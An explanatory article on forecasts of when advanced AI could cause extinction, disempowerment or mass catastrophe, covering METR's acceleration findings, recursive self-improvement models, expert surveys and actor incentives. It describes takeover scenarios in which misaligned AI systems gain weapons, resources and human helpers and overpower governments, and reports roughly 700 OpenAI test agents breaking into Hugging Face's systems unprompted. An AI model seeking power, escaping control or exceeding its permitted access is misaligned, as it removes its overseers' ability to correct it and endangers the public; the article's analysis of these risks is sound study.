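# Timelines to extreme outcomes from advanced AI, and the incentives that could lead there

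## Outcomes, milestones and actors: what the question covers

Timelines to extreme outcomes from advanced AI are estimates of when, if ever, AI might kill a large part of humanity or take away humanity's control over its future. They rest partly on technical trends and partly on guesses about what companies, governments and others will do. The subject made headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, quoted Evan Hubinger, who works on Anthropic's efforts to align AI with human values, saying much the same. But Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, wrote that no scientific method can determine the odds, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who has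 warned of catastrophe for years, called such figures a wild guess.

By November, some of the warnings were about the coming months rather than years. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months either a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone or something would overthrow the government. The magazine Mother Jones, which collected this and similar statements, called his timeline an outlier even among researchers who worry about AI takeover, and noted that many of their premises are still strongly disputed.

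### Four outcomes that people call doom

Some of this dispute is about words. Christiano's sentence joins two different events, and a person could think one of them likely and the other absurd. As Axios pointed out, "doom" means literal extinction to some speakers, and to others the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The term *extreme outcome* covers four events:

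- **Human extinction**: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- **Permanent disempowerment of humanity**: people survive, perhaps in comfort, but have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and every realistic means of regaining it.
- **A lasting seizure of power by a few people**: a small group rules everyone else with the help of AI, and nobody can remove it.
- **A catastrophe that kills a large share of humanity**: hundreds of millions or billions die, and others live on.

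The first two definitions follow *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026). The paper adds irreversible collapse, in which survivors can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Such a collapse could follow the fourth event, but would not automatically do so.

A group with laboratory skills and a capable AI model might start a pandemic that kills 10% of humanity, roughly 800 million people. The AI would only have to follow instructions, and the deaths could come within months. The other 90% would survive, along with most of the world's knowledge and many of its institutions.

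A permanent dictatorship, by contrast, need not involve mass death. The AI again does what its users tell it, but the users are now a government, a company's leadership or a faction within either, and the AI replaces the soldiers, police and clerks whose obedience rulers have always depended on. They might seize power within days, but making the regime permanent would be harder because it would have to outlast succession crises, foreign rivals and its own mistakes.

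Extinction requires more than either. People live all over the world, and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a process able to wreck every major institution would therefore still need another mechanism to kill the survivors. One candidate is an AI system that stays active after the first disaster and deliberately keeps acting against whoever is left, which a virus cannot do. Evidence that AI helps people make pathogens thus raises the probability of the 10% pandemic a good deal and the probability of extinction much less. The probability of the dictatorship depends more on who controls the strongest systems and whether those systems obey.

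Objections also need to be sorted by outcome. The Los Angeles Times reported that optimists commonly argue that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and operate things in the physical world, so governments could crack down on the most dangerous attempts. This argument has some force against extinction by an AI acting alone, but little against the dictatorship, because willing humans would do the physical work and may include the officials who would order the crackdown.

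Sienicki and Sienicki put the bookkeeping into a formula. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E any of their three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse, permanent disempowerment), and Q the probability that humanity avoids all three once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

With invented figures, a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance (Q) of avoiding a permanent endpoint afterwards make the first term 2%. If the second term is 3%, the total is 5%. Someone who trusts human resilience can argue for a high Q, which brings the first term close to zero but doesn't change the second. The second term covers a gradual process in which institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems perform better. Each handover may look reasonable on its own. The process becomes an extreme outcome only if people permanently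 lose the practical ability to take the decisions back.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against human wishes and humans can no longer stop or correct them. It is a route to an extreme outcome rather than an outcome itself, and both the pandemic and the dictatorship could happen without it.

### Capability milestones

Forecasters mostly predict when AI will reach particular capabilities, since these are easier to measure than disasters. The best-known term for such a capability is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026,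 its president, Greg Brockman, said he believed the model qualified as AGI. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to the Hindustan Times article *GPT-6 Astra*.

The wording of a question alone can shift forecasts by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could take over all human occupations, although the first kind of machine could presumably do most of what the second requires. The AI Futures Project, which cites the survey in *AI Futures Model* (2025), has largely stopped using the word AGI and instead uses milestones that each come with a test.

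| Milestone | Meaning | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated coder | AI does all the coding at an AI company | AI alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | AI chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff whose every member equals the top researcher, on 1% of the computing power, and is also an automated coder |
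| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, AI could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work | AI does those jobs with a lead over the best human twice as large as the best human's lead over the median professional |

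The tests get less reliable towards the bottom of the table. The AI Futures Project measures the gaps between people in standard deviations, and acknowledges that its step from research skill to general ability is very rough.

SAR gets so much attention because *recursive self-improvement* might follow it. This is a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, which yields better AI, which speeds up the research further. Some writers reserve the term for the extreme case. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human intervention. The loop may already have started in the looser sense, given recent evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Human researchers still run the process there, so it has not started in the strict sense.

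Whether such a loop sustains itself depends on how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as its predecessor (8.4 months, then 5.9), the infinite series adds up to 12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months. Capability would grow ever faster until it hit some limit the arithmetic leaves out. Such a self-sustaining loop is called an *intelligence explosion*. If each doubling instead takes 1.2 times as long as the last (12 months, 14.4, 17.3), progress continues but slows unless developers add something else, such as more computing power. A ratio of 0.7 is close to the median in the AI Futures Project's model of early 2025. A ratio of 1.2 is the median in its December 2025 revision, for the case in which only the AI's judgement about experiments improves. Simulations with the revised model ranged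 from a jump to superintelligence within months of SAR to a loop that failed to sustain itself.

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 work towards a goal over many steps. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in forms, researches topics online and repairs software largely on its own, and Business Standard reported that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. OpenAI placed the model's November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "Critical" level for hacking and its "High" level for AI self-improvement, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that the specialised GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. Reliability lags behind these abilities. On a test of factual recall that runs from −100 to +100,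 the best score that Tom's Hardware reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) was 54.

### Incentive, motive and intention

A company might bring about a catastrophe even though quite possibly nobody there wants one, because an actor's incentives, motives and intentions can differ completely. An *incentive* is a feature of an actor's situation that makes a course of action advantageous, whatever the actor feels. A *motive* is what the actor wants or believes, and an *intention* is the result the actor aims at with a particular act.

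Anthropic's situation in the autumn of 2026 shows how a company's incentives can differ from its motives and intentions. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, were then examining the company's internal data, and they concluded that it was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also reported that the company was preparing to sell shares on Wall Street. Amodei's stated motive is safety, and the intention behind a training run is to produce a better model. But investors, the coming share sale and rivals who can take the lead in the rankings from one week to the next all give the company incentives to move fast. If that speed raises the risk of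 losing control of AI, it does so without anyone at Anthropic wanting or intending it. Most of the harm would also fall on people outside the company. Economists call this an *external cost*, and the company need not take it into account in its decisions.

Some cynics think the largest companies stress the dangers in order to attract regulation that keeps new competitors out, the Los Angeles Times reported. That may be true, but a company can profit from a warning and still mean it. Even a sincere warning does not show outsiders how the company will behave under pressure. Companies can also act against their incentives, as OpenAI did this year when it temporarily paused the training of a powerful model, presumably to its own disadvantage. Forecasters can still use incentives to judge how actors will tend to behave, since nobody can observe their motives directly.

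### Who the actors are

Developers come first because they decide what to train, how fast, and what to release. The leading developers include the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu. The people behind each company do not all want the same thing. Investors press for speed, but in July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, signed an open letter urging the US government to coordinate a global slowdown.

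States can restrain developers, buy from them or encourage them, and can also use AI themselves to seize or entrench power. Politicians within one government may also disagree. President Donald Trump disagreed with Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, while Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to forbid work on superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules.

The actors also include small groups and individuals, such as terrorists, cults, lone attackers, and factions inside a company or government. How much they can do depends on which AI systems they can obtain. Axios noted that some developers release powerful models as open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make a model work and run it without the developer's supervision.

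AI systems count as actors only in the sense that they select and carry out steps towards a goal without human approval at each one. Sienicki and Sienicki name five properties that affect whether such a system could do large-scale damage: capability, autonomy, access to tools and permissions, persistence over time, and strategic competence. They do not list hatred or consciousness. More resources or continued operation would help with many tasks, so a system might pursue them as a means to an ordinary goal. Whether it does depends on the system and its constraints. Sienicki and Sienicki say that not every capable AI must seek power.

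Several of these actors can share responsibility. In July 2026, around 700 AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had built the agents and set their task, but had not told them to attack anyone.

### Why dates and incentives belong together

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast on 10 November 2026 that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Most forecasts of this kind include a similar condition, stated or unstated. Whether it holds depends on whether companies, investors and governments decide that slowing down is in their interest, rather than on algorithms or chips.

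To give an unconditional date, a forecaster also has to estimate the probability of a slowdown. Suppose, again with invented figures, that SAR has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so SAR would probably arrive later than 2027, even though nobody's view of the technology has changed. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also says that collective action by laboratories or governments would lengthen the timelines.

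The scenario that made 2027 famous has this fork built into it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote two endings from roughly the same premises, one in which the leading developers race on and a more hopeful one in which they slow down. (Many readers took the title for a firm prediction. For the authors 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, and their median dates were somewhat later.)

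Incentives still matter after a milestone is reached. The *arrival date* is when a capability first exists, and the *lag* is the time from then until the extreme outcome it makes possible. How long that outcome takes, and whether it happens at all, depends on whether anyone uses the capability to do harm and how hard others work to prevent it. *Dated risk* is the probability that a stated outcome has happened by a stated year, so it is subject to uncertainty about both the arrival date and the lag.

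Forecast dates also affect the incentives. Lifland and colleagues concluded from their forecast that the industry urgently needs to pause. A developer or government that believes the same forecast, and expects the first SAR to bring a decisive lead, could conclude that it must hurry, which would leave less time for oversight to improve. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can understand, monitor and interrupt. The gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. It is a way of thinking about the danger that can't yet be measured, because nobody has a common scale for the two. Still, it explains why a shift of a year or two in an arrival date can matter so much, since the people responsible for control may need that time to catch up.

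## Forecasting when the dangerous capabilities arrive

Forecast arrival dates can differ by many years depending on the method used. Some forecasters extend a measured trend, some build a model in which AI speeds up its own development, and some ask experts for their best guess. These methods have produced dates including early 2027, 2047 and 2116, though the dates don't all refer to the same capability.

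### From task length to a date

AI models soon reach top marks on any given test, and scores on the harder test that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR got around this problem in 2025. METR rated tasks from three collections by how long they take a skilled person. They ranged from single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts spend eight hours. METR then tested AI models from the previous six years on these tasks, fitted a curve for each model showing how success falls as tasks get longer, and read off the length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's *50% time horizon*. It measures the time a person would need, and the AI may finish much sooner.

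To get a date from this, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a required task length. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR's original estimate of the doubling time was seven months. If a dangerous capability requires tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours, the horizon must grow about 35-fold, which is 5.1 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes 36 months, until November 2028. METR's January 2026 revision showed faster recent growth. A doubling time of four months, roughly the recent pace, moves the date to August 2027.

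| Required task length | Doublings needed | Date if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Date if it doubles every 4 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A working week (40 hours) | 3.1 | September 2027 | November 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | 5.1 | November 2028 | August 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 8.7 | December 2030 | October 2028 |

With the slower doubling time, the date varies by more than three years depending on the required task length alone, and nobody knows which length is right. A week may be enough to write and test a piece of research software, but running a research programme takes months or years and may also require skills that none of METR's tasks test.

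The required reliability matters almost as much. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5's horizon at an 80% success rate was only 27 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings shorter. If both horizons grow at the same pace, requiring 80% reliability adds two years to every date in the seven-month column and about 14 months to every date in the four-month column.

Success on a test can also overstate how useful the work is. METR's *Notes*, a collection of its rougher research updates, reports that software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. Second Thoughts concluded that the original task-length study provides little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The trend has since become steeper, but also harder to measure. By May 2026 METR regarded readings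 above 16 hours as unreliable because it had too few tasks of that length, and a forecast for 2027 relies most on that part of the curve.

### Has progress sped up?

A constant doubling time is an assumption. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested it on four measures of capability by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted data not used in the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. An invention like that can speed up progress without AI accelerating AI research, and its effect may run out.

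In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered whether Anthropic had started a new trend with Claude Mythos, a model with dramatic hacking abilities. He thought it was too early to tell, because Mythos was a single data point and could reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic might not be able to sustain.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, gave outsiders their best evidence so far on this question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with key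 staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free access to its models.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts scores from many tests on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic's models are now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, which rules out Todd's alternative explanation, at least at Anthropic.

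The number depends a good deal on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own figure could be the better guide to real progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also names two limits that apply under both explanations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

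How much of the speed-up comes from AI is harder to establish. METR guesses that AI accounts for a majority, perhaps 80%, of the present acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's employees put the effect of AI much higher. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey and noted how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

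Other evidence on individual productivity is less dramatic but points the same way. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimates were that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Anthropic says its staff merge eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes each researcher more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simplified case where coding has a weight of one third in research output and everything else stays the same, eight times the code yields 8^(1/3) = 2 times the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. AI may well write longer code, in which case the eightfold increase implies a smaller productivity gain.

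Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published report. METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed within weeks. His agreement is some evidence, but it doesn't let outsiders check the 80% figure.

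OpenAI's report of 18 November suggests less dramatic progress. By the company's own version of the capabilities index, its leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). This makes it risky to treat Anthropic's figure as the pace of the whole field. It doesn't refute METR's finding, because the two periods overlap and an average since August 2025 would hide a jump that came only in the last few months.

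OpenAI's researchers are using AI far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents now complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. In October the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62% more than in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that such activity figures do not show that science is progressing faster. Researchers may also have changed which tasks they give to agents.

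One answer in the report helps explain how heavy use of agents can bring a modest gain. OpenAI's research staff were asked what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and their median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This implies that 60 people with agents are worth about 100 without them, or 1.67 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, but the result is far below 12. Research would speed up by less than 1.67 times, because it also needs computing power for experiments. If the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times experiment compute, then 1.67 times the labour with the same compute gives 1.29 times the pace.

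### Models in which AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Model, from the AI Futures Project, calculates how such a gain affects later progress. At each point, it estimates how much coding work AI can take over and how good AI's *research taste* is, meaning its judgement about which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It uses these estimates, along with the human staff and the computing power available for experiments, to calculate how fast the software improves. Better software and more chips produce a more capable AI, and the model then repeats the calculation with that AI.

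A made-up example shows how much of the change in date comes from the loop. Suppose SAR is two years away at the historical pace. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and that pace holds, the wait falls from 24 months to 14. If the speed-up also grows, from 1.7 to 2.1, 2.6 and 3.2 over four equal stretches of progress, the wait falls to under 11 months. Most of the reduction comes from the speed-up that already exists, which is why METR's estimate influenced forecasters so much.

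In their post of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's figures that progress is currently 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. (Roughly, if 80% of a 90% acceleration is due to AI, the factor is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the square-root rule above, labour would have to be multiplied by 1.7² ≈ 2.9. They also say that AI's contribution is now five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

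Their own model had not led them to expect this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version, with Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, had put the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 at under 4%. At the time, Kokotajlo forecast a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. They all now expect SAR in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown, and they put the chance of TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, at 35% to 65% before 2028. They reached the new dates by several methods.

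| Method | SAR date | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertain parameters | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour productivity exponentially | Mid-2028 | Self-reports may be too high; an exponential may be too slow |
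| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI carries out | Late 2027 | Assumes no further speed-up from automation |
| Extend the growing research gain per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | December 2027 if self-reports are right; July 2027 if all the speed-up came in the last 12 months | Depends on when the speed-up began |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that software improvements alone can sustain the loop |
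| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | Median of February 2027 | Takes METR's estimate as given |

Several of these methods draw on the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among six independent forecasts would be. The Anthropic figures behind the late-2027 date use the company's scale of automation. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person oversees it. The share of Anthropic's AI research at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% in early 2028, and a curve that steepens in the middle reaches it sooner. But even 100% at level 4 would not be SAR, which requires the AI to choose and interpret experiments as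 well as the best people do. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

The February 2027 median deserves more suspicion than the rest. The group kept the model and its parameter ranges and discarded every simulation that failed to match the 1.7-fold speed-up. Such a speed-up was very unlikely under the model, so the surviving runs come from its extreme end. This procedure also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose METR's evidence were ten times as likely to appear if the true speed-up is at least 1.7 as it would be otherwise. A prior probability of 4% would then rise to only 29%. Anyone who thinks the old model was wrong can start from a higher prior, but has less reason to trust its simulations. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, which makes the recent growth less steep, the predicted dates moved later. The group calls its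 search for what went wrong in the model highly preliminary and warns that it wrote the post in a hurry.

A related model produced a much later forecast. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR reduced the AI Futures approach to eight parameters and forecast 99% automation of AI research around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*. His forecast predates METR's visit to Anthropic, and 99% automation is not quite the same milestone as SAR. Still, the five-year gap between the two forecasts suggests that such models are sensitive to their inputs.

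### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Economists who study growth have a compact way of putting the question. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the amount of research effort. The growth rate of S is then

g = c × R^λ / S^β

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software means proportionally more AI researchers, so R grows in step with S and the growth rate becomes c × S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up by itself. If β is larger, growth slows down even though AI does all the work.

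Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The ratio of 0.7 that produces an intelligence explosion means that λ exceeds β by about 0.5, and the ratio of 1.2 means that β exceeds λ by about 0.26. The two scenarios therefore differ by less than 0.8 in the value of β−λ, and nobody has measured these exponents precisely.

Limited computing power can also keep the loop from sustaining itself. If experiments need computing power that AI researchers can't replace, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the useful effort. If effort grows only as S^a, with a below 1, growth speeds up only if a × λ is larger than β. With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the loop sustains itself if a = 1 but fails if a = 0.5, because a × λ is then only 0.4. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss a new paper that models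 whether the feedback could be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

SAR does not depend on a positive answer, because several of the extrapolations above reach it in 2027 or 2028 without any further speed-up from automation. The exponents matter more for what follows SAR, particularly whether superintelligence arrives months or many years later.

### Asking experts

Surveys leave the choice of model to the respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asked when unaided machines would do the work better and more cheaply than people, and the median answers were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the results.

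A gap of 69 years can hardly reflect what the field knows about AI. Different respondents answered the two questions, but random differences between large groups are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Perhaps people who read "occupation" imagine a surgeon or a judge and think of everything that might stand in the way, while those who read "task" imagine an item on a test. Respondents also tend to give later dates when the survey asks for the probability by a fixed year than when it asks for the year at a fixed probability. The forecasts change quickly; a year earlier, the answer to the question about tasks had been 2060.

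The survey and a forecast of SAR in 2027 could both be right, because SAR concerns one profession, at companies with unusual amounts of data and money for automating it, whereas the survey's question about every task includes physical work. But anyone who accepts both SAR in 2027 and the survey's 2047 must believe that AI would take two decades to get from research to the remaining tasks. The November forecast gives substantial probability to TED-AI before 2028, which clearly implies no such delay for cognitive work. The survey answers also predate METR's report by about three years. We don't know how far the respondents would now change their minds, though those who had never seen inside an AI company had good reason to follow the slower public trend.

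### What "SAR in 2027" has to assume

A forecast of SAR in 2027 depends on the present acceleration being real and mostly due to AI. The best argument for this is METR's access to models and data that outsiders never see. The best argument against it is the spread of the estimates: 1.9 for Anthropic, 1.4 for all developers, and roughly 1.2 from OpenAI's comparison with Epoch AI. The lower figures would make the straight-line forecasts later, possibly by years. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the report should not have surprised anyone, since the companies had been saying similar things, and Anthropic's estimate six weeks earlier was already at least 1.5. That makes a statistical fluke seem less likely, but it isn't an independent check, because most of the evidence comes from the same company.

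The forecast also depends on progress on well-specified tasks carrying over to research judgement, where the evidence is weakest. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve its models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. Two months later, the researchers who did the same work on GPT-6.2 Astra described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, and one credited it with key insights. Other teams still credited people with all the ideas they named. Two months and a few interviews are too little to establish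 a trend, but they show why one OpenAI researcher had no confidence that the human advantage in ideas would last.

A further assumption is that no other bottleneck limits progress first. If agents did 60% of research instantly and the remaining 40% took as long as before, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI warned in September that tasks which resist automation could constrain progress, and that computing power could become a tighter limit as others ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, slightly later than the new forecasts for SAR. METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident in this finding, its view changed several times during the visit as it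 learned more details, and Anthropic redacted the analysis. Outsiders can reasonably give the finding some weight, but not enough to rule out a delay of a year or two.

Finally, the November forecast assumes that the companies keep going without a substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters themselves call for one. If there is a pause and SAR does not arrive in 2027, the missed date will be little evidence of whether they judged the technology correctly.

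## How long harm would take once the capabilities exist

Forecasters who agree on when AI capabilities will arrive can still disagree by decades about when harm would occur. Suppose two people expect SAR at the end of 2027. One expects human extinction two and a half years later, in mid-2030. The other thinks AI would need 30 years to become part of the systems through which it could do that much damage, so even the worst case falls in 2057, and people would have a generation to prevent it. Better evidence about AI research would not resolve their disagreement, because it is about how long harm would take after SAR arrives.

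Writers choose different start and end points when they measure the lag between capability and harm. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI passes the human level around mid-2027 and becomes superintelligent by early 2028, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In one possible ending, it destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră cu privire la* (2026). Even in this very fast scenario, the lag is about three years from human-level AI and about two and a half from superintelligence.

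A timeline may end at the outcome itself or at the moment when nobody can prevent it any more. Zvi Mowshowitz considers it unlikely but realistic that humanity passes a point of no return during 2027. Everyone might still be alive then, so a forecast that humanity loses control in 2027 can describe the same future as a forecast that everyone dies in 2030.

### Months to a few years

The fastest account runs from automated research to the defeat of governments:

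1. Automated AI research sets off an intelligence explosion, which produces superintelligence within months or a year or two.
2. The resulting systems pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and their developers fail to notice or correct this.
3. The systems develop new weapons and gain enough machines, money and human helpers to use them.
4. They overpower governments before anyone manages to shut them down.
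5. For extinction, they must also kill the survivors or make the planet uninhabitable.

According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra of METR expects that AI systems produced by such a feedback loop could very quickly develop novel weapons and easily overpower human civilisation. Her claim covers the third and fourth premises and assumes the first.

Paul Christiano's warning also stops short of the fifth premise. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he says no model or comparable set of past events can supply a number. He describes a takeover as AI systems being in control, with anyone who tried to stop them as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards, but he would regard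 it as the end of human self-determination even if nobody did.

In support of the first premise, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-level AI would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, because computers that learn to do a task at all usually end up far better at it than people. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one. But a Go program can play millions of games against itself on a computer, and the result of each game is certain. Mathematics and much of programming offer similar feedback, but weapons and factories don't, because each trial uses up materials and time. The first premise could therefore be true even if what the third describes takes much longer than this account allows.

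The AI Futures Project has moved its arrival dates later and then earlier since it published *AI 2027*. Its early 2026 revision put superintelligence at 2034 but gave no date for the destruction of humanity, HotNews.ro notes. The two and a half years come from a story written to be concrete, and they are much harder to check than a trend in benchmark scores.

### Years to decades, with no single event

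Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how humanity could lose control without a coup, a conspiracy among AI systems or any sudden jump in capability. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including work, decision-making, art and companionship.
2. Economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they could not thrive without human participation.
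3. Once they can, the pressure on them to keep serving people weakens.
4. Companies and governments that keep people involved lose out to those that don't.
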